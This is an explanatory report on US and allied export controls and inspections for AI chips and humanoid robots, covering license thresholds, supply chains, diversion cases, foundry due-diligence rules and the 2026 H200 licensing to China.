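# Export controls and on-site inspections for AI chips and robots

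## What export controls and inspections are, and how chips and robots reach their users

Export controls are laws that require government permission before listed goods, software or know-how leave a country or pass to certain users. Inspections are visits in which officials check what goods are there and who has them. Governments have long used both on nuclear material, toxic chemicals and missile parts. In October 2022 the United States placed broad export controls on advanced AI chips, the processors that companies link by the thousand to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Robots are a newer candidate for both measures, but they are harder to control because many more firms can build them.

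### What a license covers

The permission is called a license, and it often comes with conditions about who may hold the goods and where. In the United States, the agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department with one arm for licensing and another for enforcement. Much of its work concerns dual-use goods, which BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to its rules, describes as items that have civil uses as well as military, terrorist or uses related to weapons of mass destruction. Servers full of AI chips fit that description. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, lists a contract for a facial-recognition server at Minzu University of China, tied to a "smart classroom" project. The group flags the contract because the Chinese government has a record of using facial recognition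 against ethnic minorities, which would take the same hardware.

According to BIS, only a relatively small percentage of the exports subject to its rules require a license application. Whether an export needs a license depends on the item and the destination country, and sometimes on the end user or end use. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which excludes shipping agents and other intermediaries. The end use is what that person will do with the item. The same chip can therefore need a license when it goes to one company but not when it goes to another in the same country.

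US rules also continue to apply after goods leave the country. BIS calls sending a server from California to Singapore an export, sending it on from Singapore to China a reexport, and handing it to another company inside Singapore an in-country transfer. Each can need a license. The rules also cover some chips that have never been in the United States. A foreign-made AI chip falls under them if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it was made in a plant that is itself such a product. Without that provision, the controls would not cover most of the chips they target, because the leading AI chips are made in Taiwan.

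Diversion is moving a controlled item to a place, user or use without authorization. Epoch AI, a research institute, collected allegations that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of chips diverted or missing by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

### Why licensing and inspection go together

An export license specifies where goods should be, but it does not keep them there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three abilities that the US chip controls rely on: checking the end user after the sale, noticing diversion through third countries, and stopping a barred company from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, so someone has to inspect in person or find a good substitute for inspection.

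US law lets BIS carry out inspections abroad, with pre-license checks before it approves a sale and post-shipment verifications after delivery. Under the regulations, its officials must act consistently with the host government's laws as far as possible. A host government that objects to a visit can make it very difficult.

An inspector can count the servers in a rack, but the count means little without a record of how many should be there and their serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) makes this point, but adds that a visitor can tell something is wrong without serial numbers if the building is plainly too small for the very large number of chips it should hold. Existing US records help only partly, because license applications and export filings show the total a customer has received over the years, which may be quite different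 from what is in the building today.

Good records are not enough either, because an inspector who only compares serial-number stickers with a list can miss a diversion. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop*. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the group set out non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China.

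### Who licenses and who inspects

China's Ministry of Commerce controls exports from China, roughly as BIS does for the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses to export several rare-earth metals and magnets that contain them, which directly affects robots.

The best-known inspectors work for international bodies, which enter countries that have agreed by treaty to let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Ansari describes its method as bookkeeping for declared material, visits, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. The agency depends on the consent of its members and has no power to shut down a plant. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts chemicals into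 schedules by risk and lets one member state demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another that it suspects.

Governments, not these two bodies, issue export licenses. Governments try to keep their lists of controlled goods consistent through associations such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. There are proposals for an international inspectorate for AI chips, but nobody has set one up.

### From chip designer to data center

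An AI chip starts as a design, most likely at Nvidia. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put Nvidia's share of the design market for data-center GPUs, the type of processor most AI developers use, at over 90%. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market for the more advanced processes (10 nanometers and below), and Samsung had the rest. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon.

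Each silicon wafer leaves the foundry carrying many chips. A packaging plant cuts it up, mounts each chip with fast memory, and tests the result. TSMC also does much of this work for AI chips, so a regulator could track nearly every unit up to this point by dealing with a handful of companies.

Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE then install the chips in servers, commonly eight to a machine. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from the server builder, and others through distributors. There are only a few big distributors (Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), and they rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are many small firms all over the world.

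Chips are easiest to lose track of when they are resold. Reuters notes that diverted servers usually travel through third countries and intermediary companies. Each extra sale adds another company whose records are needed to trace a chip to its end user. US law only weakly discourages diversion through resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the goods, although they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but investigators generally need another government's help to see their records. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through sales records is not feasible. C4ADS, which focuses on enforcement, takes a compatible view that the rules already require exporters to trace end users down the chain, and that the remaining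 gaps call for stronger and more consistent checks on intermediaries.

The number of firms falls again at the data center stage, at least for the largest sites. Outside China, three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold most of the data centers that can train large models. But most AI developers rent computing power over the internet, so the owner of the chips is often not the user. Until November 2026, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centers without a license, and Chinese firms could then rent the capacity from China. In such a case the chips stay where they are allowed to be, and an inspector who counted the servers would find none missing.

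### From magnet to humanoid robot

Humanoid robots are assembled from parts made by several industries, and the supply chokepoints are in particular parts. No single manufacturer is as central to robots as TSMC is to AI chips.

The first of them is the magnet. The electric motors in a robot's joints need magnets that are strong for their weight. In practice, this means rare-earth magnets, and China makes around nine in ten of those. The motors come next. A typical humanoid has 20 to 30 or more, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which described the supply chain to BIS in 2025. A motor on its own turns too fast and with too little force to move a limb, so each one drives a set of precision gears. Japanese firms are strong in precision gears, and one of them, Harmonic Drive Systems, has 80% of the market for the kinds it produces. The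 motor, gears, sensors and control electronics can also come as a single unit, called an integrated joint.

The remaining parts are easier to find, except for good touch sensors, the lack of which CSET calls acute. The robot needs two to four depth cameras, force sensors in the main joints, balance sensors, and touch sensors in the hands. It carries a battery of perhaps 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours and one or more onboard computers, usually with a processor for running AI models. CSET observes that for many robot makers, batteries from China's CATL, cameras from Japan's Sony and microcontrollers from the Dutch firm NXP are sufficient, all ordinary catalog products.

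Robots differ most from chips at the assembly stage. CSET cites a list of at least 38 companies developing 47 humanoid models, with at least twice as many firms in China as in the United States and no established leader. Each company draws up its own parts list. (The market for factory robot arms is more settled, with four firms holding an estimated 75% of it worldwide.) The buyers are mostly other companies, such as carmakers and warehouse operators. Neither side has much reason to publish what it sold or bought, and no one has a reliable count of the machines by location.

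A government that wanted to control humanoid robots might therefore restrict magnets or gears, which few companies make. But hardly any supplier makes parts only for robots. The same companies sell to the car and aircraft industries, which buy far more, so a license requirement on a gear would affect those industries too.

### What makes a good easy to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why computing hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large installations are detectable. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Their performance is quantifiable, and their supply chain is concentrated. Data, algorithms and skilled people are less detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and their supply is less concentrated.

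Excludability does not help much in comparing physical goods, because a drum of chemicals or a robot is excludable too. For export control, it is more useful to ask whether a buyer who is refused can use a substitute, so the scores below rate that instead. They are rough judgments, and several could be one step higher or lower.

| Good | Few makers | No substitute | Countable units | Visible use |
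|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High: one dominant foundry, one maker of its key machines | Medium: more chips of a weaker kind, or rented ones | High: separate items with serial numbers | High in big clusters, low in small ones |
| Humanoid robots | Low for whole robots, high for some magnets and gears | Low: dozens of rival makers | High: separate machines | Low: one robot can work alone, indoors |
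| Enriched uranium | High: few enrichment plants | High: plutonium is the main alternative | Medium: inspectors weigh and sample it | High: radiation and traces in the environment |
| Nerve-agent ingredients | Low: many chemical companies | Medium: several production routes | Low: bulk liquids that plants use up | Low: looks like ordinary chemical production |

Uranium is the first comparison people in this field make for AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says the aim is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Chips may be easier to control in one respect, the number of manufacturers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

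Unlike nuclear material, chips give off no radiation, so a border guard with a detector cannot pick them out of a container. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes another difference. Once developers have used the chips to train a model, anyone who obtains the model's files can copy them, so control over the hardware no longer determines who has the capability.

Sources disagree about how well chips score on "no substitute". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that the concentration of chipmaking will last, because it took decades and trillions of dollars to develop. Ansari is less confident and cites evidence that some Chinese-made chips are approaching recent Western designs. If that continues, chips will score lower on both "few makers" and "no substitute", because the same new factories would count against both. Better algorithms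 have a similar effect, because each year it takes less computing power to reach a given level of performance, although developers at the frontier keep using more.

A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. Smaller sites are easier to hide, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several locations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore propose tracking chips from the factories onward instead of searching for secret data centers. Their argument depends on the supply chain staying narrow.

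Export controls on AI chips affect relatively little harmless business, since data-center AI chips were under 1% of all high-end chips in 2022. Controls on phosphorus trichloride affect much more, because it is used in pesticides and flame retardants and can also be used to make nerve agents. Controls on robot gears and magnets would be more like those on phosphorus trichloride, because these parts also have many harmless uses. Finished humanoids are easy to count, but they can work in any building with a power socket.

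## Deciding which chips need a license

A license requirement only works if an exporter and a customs officer can agree on whether a chip needs a license. US rules describe AI chips by measurable properties, which the manufacturer can work out from the design. A list of product names would become outdated whenever a manufacturer released a slightly different product under a new name.

These descriptions are in the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of controlled goods. AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers and components that contain them have the code 4A090. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* sets no separate performance limits for 4A090. A server falls under 4A090 if any chip inside it meets the limits in 3A090. Several other entries have a ".z" paragraph for the same purpose, so a server that also counts as, say, encryption equipment is still subject to the control.

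### Total processing performance and performance density

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, and it counts as two operations. Most of an AI model's computation consists of these. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count them this way already, so one can multiply the published speed by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length evens this out. If different bit lengths still give different results, the highest result is used.

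Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. BIS excludes sparsity, which halves the speed to 989.5 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same TPP for the H100, about 36,000 for the newer B200 and about 54,000 for the B300. The B300's higher score comes from its faster 4-bit arithmetic. It is no faster than the B200 at 8 bits, so customers that never use 4-bit numbers don't benefit from the difference.

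The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. BIS uses density because a limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around with more, smaller chips. A chip a quarter of the size has about a quarter of the TPP but the same density.

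BIS set the present limits for processors in October 2023:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers, which excludes phone processors and most gaming cards from the controls. The limits are strict for data-center chips. To avoid both categories, a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need a density below 1.6, which means spreading that performance over about 3,000 square millimeters of modern silicon. That is more than three times the size of the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimeters.

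Neither measure covers memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. Bandwidth often determines how fast a trained model can produce text, because the chip has to read much of the model again for each new word. A third category, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. It applies to HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included all HBM in production when BIS wrote the rule.

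### How the thresholds moved

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China to fit the rules in force at the time. The table compares these chips with the ones they replaced.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Controlled under October 2022 limits | Controlled under October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
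| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

The October 2022 rule created 3A090, which according to BIS (2023) was meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. A chip needed a license if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The limits were just low enough to include the A100, Nvidia's top chip of 2020. The rule included link speed because training a large model takes many chips in constant communication. Within months Nvidia was selling the A800 in China, and later the H800. Both had slower links but were otherwise about as powerful as the chips they were based on.

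In October 2023 BIS replaced the link speed criterion with performance density, which put both chips under control. It also asked exporters to notify it before shipping China some weaker chips, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes as a "gray zone". To address resale through third countries, BIS expanded the license requirement to cover 43 countries, as well as companies elsewhere with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

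Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just under the new limits, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a density of 2.9 against 3.2. It had only 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, which made it much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license anyway, because of its memory and link bandwidth. This closed the gap, but the government did not publish a new threshold, so other companies could not look up the limit in advance. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed license applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions.

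The December 2024 rule covered memory and chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the hardware controls had concentrated on processors. A Chinese company with its own processor could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad, mostly from South Korea, and combine the two. BIS therefore added 3A090.c, along with new controls on equipment. It also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations that cannot receive controlled goods without a license.

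In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide. BIS wrote it because chips could go to almost any country outside the 43, where Chinese companies could rent them or smugglers could buy them. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could import chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries could get practically none, and the large group in between could get them up to a limit.

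Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The administration said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. BIS never enforced the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations. In August 2026, the eCFR still listed a license requirement for 4A090.a computers going to any country.

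BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order on terminology. The new rule addresses some of the same problems with narrower measures. It requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable, but exempts buyers with a US parent company if the seller files monthly reports. It also restricts data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

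### Chips made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule brings Taiwanese-made AI chips under US law. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* quotes the definition of a direct product as "the immediate product" of using a technology or software.

AI chips made in Taiwan for a company in Singapore can be subject to US export rules even if they contain no American parts. The rules apply if the factory etches the chips with machines built on US technology and the chips meet the limits in 3A090. They still apply after a Taiwanese company has put the chips into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule extended this provision to chips going anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that extension when it removed the rest of the rule.

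BIS enforces the principle against companies in allied countries. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a penalty of about $36 million against the German company Bosch in June 2026, under an older version of the rule that concerns Huawei. Two Bosch subsidiaries had made sensors and software for Huawei in Germany without the required US licenses. They needed the licenses because their plants' essential equipment came from US technology.

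The rule is harder to enforce inside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere risked violating US law, since the chips were probably made with US technology and without a license. A Chinese company that has already lost access to American suppliers has less reason to take that warning seriously than a European company, which needs American suppliers and customers.

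### The foundry presumption

A foundry can have trouble telling whether it is making an AI chip. It receives a layout to print, but the customer may later combine several pieces of silicon in one package, and may lie about what they are for. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon from TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC years before. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the part.

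BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). This rule is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule and has stayed in force. Foundries and the companies that package and test chips must now presume that a processor made at the 16/14-nanometer level or below belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The nanometer figures refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the foundry and its customer, so an unclear case needs a license.

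The rule offered three ways to overcome it:

- The designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has vetted it, or "authorized", a temporary status for designers from Taiwan and a list of friendly countries. The designer then vouches for the chip's performance.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
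- An approved packaging company confirms the same.

The transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP. A foundry can estimate the count from the chip's layout without knowing how fast the customer will run the chip or what software will run on it. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so a threshold of 30 billion is well below the count for a leading AI chip but above that of most phone processors.

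A Chinese designer without BIS approval could still use the second and third routes if its chip was small enough. The November 2026 rule closed this gap by denying both routes to any designer that is located or has its ultimate parent company in China, another country in the older licensing groups, or one of the five newly controlled countries. These designers generally need their own approved or authorized status. A foundry also needs a license to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination for a designer with neither status.

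The narrower rule affects many chips that are not meant for data centers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtains a US license, which limits most Chinese designers to the much older 28- and 40-nanometer processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments for designers outside China, and that the affected products included processors for phones and self-driving cars. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and have to wait for full approval. Designers that qualify can keep authorized status for up to 180 days after 31 December 2026 if they apply for approval by that date.

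### Controlling the machines that make chips

A government can also restrict the equipment that a country would need to make its own chips. The US has done this since October 2022, again using measurable properties to define what is restricted. One such property for lithography machines is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the next. The strictest category for deep-ultraviolet immersion machines covers those with an overlay of 1.5 nanometers or less, and a less strict category extends to 2.4 nanometers. The list also covers know-how that would raise the output of certain machines by more than 1%.

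The December 2024 rule extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip. Because BIS told exporters to presume that all such equipment contains one, Mondaq's article on the memory rule concludes that the provision applies to "virtually every piece" of it in the world. But BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, where the most important foreign suppliers are, because both countries have their own controls.

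Allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment differ from the American ones, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to remove the differences. It would give allied governments a deadline to match US restrictions on selling and servicing this equipment in China. If they missed it, the US would apply its own controls to their companies' machines through the foreign direct product rule. This would close a gap, but it would also put pressure on the governments whose cooperation the existing controls depend on.

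Chipmaking machines are in some ways easier to control than chips because they come from a few companies, are hard to smuggle, and need regular spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. But a ban on new machines doesn't cover those already in China, and it can take years to affect chip production. Chip controls work immediately, but they give Chinese buyers a strong reason to support domestic chipmakers. The two kinds of control therefore work better together. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are a useful addition because only three companies make nearly all of it.

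Companies can also evade or misapply equipment controls. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments. According to Miller & Chevalier, the company had moved assembly and testing of partly US-made machines to South Korea after one of its customers was added to the Entity List, and wrongly treated the machines as foreign.

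### One chip or the total

A limit on each chip applies equally to a university with eight H100s and a company with 20,000, although only the company could train a leading model. A limit on a buyer's total computing power is closer to what governments worry about. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer in most countries buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. The November 2026 rule on data centers applies when Chinese or other embargoed customers have access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review puts that at 758 H100s, or four racks of B300s.

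The Commerce Department also drafted a system based on the total number of chips in early 2026, but later withdrew it. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* says that orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would have had quick approval, buyers placing larger orders would have had to accept on-site inspections, and projects of 200,000 or more chips would have needed an agreement between governments.

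A limit on a buyer's total is harder to apply than a limit on each chip, because the seller has to know who owns the buyer and what it already has. A buyer can split its orders among several companies, and a data center can link up with others, which is why the November rule counts linked data centers together. A chip's TPP is the same whoever buys it, and anyone can check it from the data sheet. It makes sense to use the chip limit to decide which goods to watch and the total to decide which customers to scrutinize, but the totals are reliable only if the records used to calculate them are accurate.

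### Fixed or rising limits

The TPP limit of 4,800 has stayed the same since 2022, while chips have become much faster. The B300's TPP is 11 times the limit. As chips improve, a fixed limit covers more ordinary products. In October 2023 it already covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

For general-purpose computers, BIS has instead raised the limit over time so that it would not cover ordinary office equipment. The limit, which uses an older measure called weighted teraflops, was 0.75 in 2006 and is 70 today. The foundry rule also raises its limit for chips without HBM, but by less, from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

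The better approach depends on the control's purpose. If the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind the United States, the limit should rise as American chips improve. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, the limit should not rise, and arguably it should even fall, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chip. The US has stated both aims at different times, and its present rules are a compromise. Whether a chip needs a license still depends on the 4,800 limit, while whether an application to sell it to China has much chance of approval depends on the newer limit of 21,000.

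Companies can plan for a rising limit more easily if the government publishes the schedule in advance. Advance notice is riskier when a limit is about to become stricter. When a commenter on the October 2022 rule suggested longer delays before future rules took effect, BIS replied that delaying that rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

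## Checking buyers and setting license conditions

The limits in 3A090 determine which chips need a license, but whether a sale should go ahead depends mostly on the buyer. Sellers do much of the checking because they know the customer and have to fill in the application. BIS and other departments then review the sellers' findings.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 100 servers from an American server builder. Each server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips, 800 in total.

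The builder starts by classifying the goods. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same TPP, 15,832, which puts the chip in 3A090.a and the server in 4A090. The buyer is not American-owned, so the builder needs a license to export the servers to Malaysia.

The builder then screens everyone involved in the sale, including resellers and freight companies, against the Entity List and a similar list of military end users. Software can do this in seconds, but it only finds names on the lists, and a listed buyer can cheaply register a new company under a different name.

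For that reason the builder also traces who owns the buyer. If the ultimate parent company is in China, BIS will presume that it should deny the application. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the agency extended the restrictions on listed companies in September 2025 to any firm at least 50% owned by them. The rule adds stakes together, so it would cover a buyer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. A smaller but significant stake counts as a warning sign. BIS (2025) suspended the rule about six weeks later, until 9 November 2026. During the suspension, the lists apply only to the companies they name.

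Next, the buyer signs an end-use statement stating who will use the servers, where, and for what. A dishonest buyer will sign this too, so the builder also compares the order with the buyer's business. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws 25 megawatts, so 800 chips need about one megawatt. A buyer with a real data center can show an electricity contract of that size, a lease, and some evidence of paying customers.

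The builder files the application through BIS's online system, SNAP-R. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments can approve it, deny it or return it without action. Zonebourse's *Les États-Unis ont approuvé 192 licences d'exportation pour des entreprises chinoises* reports that of 242 applications for sales to blacklisted Chinese companies in early 2022, the government approved 192, denied 19 and returned 31. The Commerce Department said most of the goods were low-technology, and exporters tend to apply for licenses they expect to get, so the approval rate may make the review look more lenient than it is. For the Malaysian order, the officials would also consider how good Malaysia's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

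A license is usually valid for four years, and many exporters never ship the full amount it allows. BIS can attach conditions, such as requiring the servers to stay in a named building, forbidding resale, or requiring regular reports. Conditions let BIS approve a sale it would otherwise refuse, provided that someone can check whether the buyer follows them.

### "Knowledge" and red flags

Some exports need a license only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. The US definition of knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness if a seller disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. So a sales manager who tells staff not to ask who owns a customer is not protected by ignorance.

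A company can also be held responsible for what its lower-level employees know. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to a $95 million penalty in July 2025. It admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed technology to developers of military supercomputers.

A red flag is a fact that suggests a sale may not be what it seems. BIS's examples include a buyer with little business history, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of work, and a freight company named as the final destination. The seller has to look into a red flag, and can go ahead if there is an innocent explanation that holds up. Otherwise the seller must drop the sale or give BIS the facts and apply for a license.

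Sellers could traditionally take a customer's word for how it would use the goods unless there was a red flag. This keeps ordinary trade moving, but it works poorly against a buyer who knows which facts sellers look for.

### H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it should deny licenses to send chips like the H200 to China. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below the newer limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, as long as they were already on sale in the United States. To qualify, the exporter must certify or show that:

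- Filling the order will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP of that chip model sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- An independent American laboratory will test every shipment in the United States and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses itself.
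- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no forbidden party will use them, even remotely.
- The buyer has know-your-customer checks and physical security, both of which the exporter describes to BIS.
- BIS has a list of any customers who will rent the chips from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are there.
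- A buyer that rents out the chips will not give models trained on them to anyone missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

The 50% cap counts shipments from when the chip first shipped to American customers. If American customers have received a million H200s, China can have up to 500,000. The cap rises with American sales, and each eligible model has its own. These caps keep China's supply of a given chip below America's, but they do not limit the total computing power China can accumulate.

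Testing confirms what the chips can do, but not where they end up. It also brings Taiwanese-made chips through the United States, where the government can tax them. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that President Trump, who had promised the government a 25% cut of the sales, imposed a 25% tariff on such chips the day after BIS released the rule.

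The conditions about the buyer are weaker because they consist mostly of statements that the exporter collects from a company in China. BIS can check these statements by any method it considers appropriate, but no condition requires the buyer to admit an inspector.

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on approvals of AI chip exports to China. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, or about 26%. Measured by TPP, the approved chips amount to roughly three times all the chips in Epoch AI's count of alleged diversion. The department cleared Tencent to receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips,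 and all are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. The department replied that its rule adds significant national security requirements.

Far fewer chips have reached China. In May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "very few" shipments, according to the South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports China remain trivial despite approvals*. Nvidia has since said it no longer ships H200s to China. The January rule is still in force, so Nvidia could resume sales under license, and AMD can sell its own chips the same way.

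Some members of Congress want a say in these decisions. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in December 2025, would require the government to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as the H20 are sold to adversary countries, and would give lawmakers 30 days to respond. Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) compares this to the way Congress reviews arms sales. Under that procedure, the president can veto a vote to block a sale, so lawmakers usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop one. The version the committee approved in January 2026 would also ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. The ban would constrain the president more than the review would, because the administration could not lift it by changing a regulation.

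### Renting chips through another country

A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them in a neighboring country. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centers there began to serve Chinese customers. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this.

A seller needs a license to send AI chips or servers to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100 chips, which would fill 95 servers and draw a little under one megawatt.

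The threshold applies to the computing power that these customers can use, whatever the size of the sale, so once a data center is over it, even a single extra server needs a license. The 800 H200s in the Malaysian example have a combined TPP of 12.7 million. The data center would be over the threshold if Chinese companies rented all of them, but well under it if they rented half.

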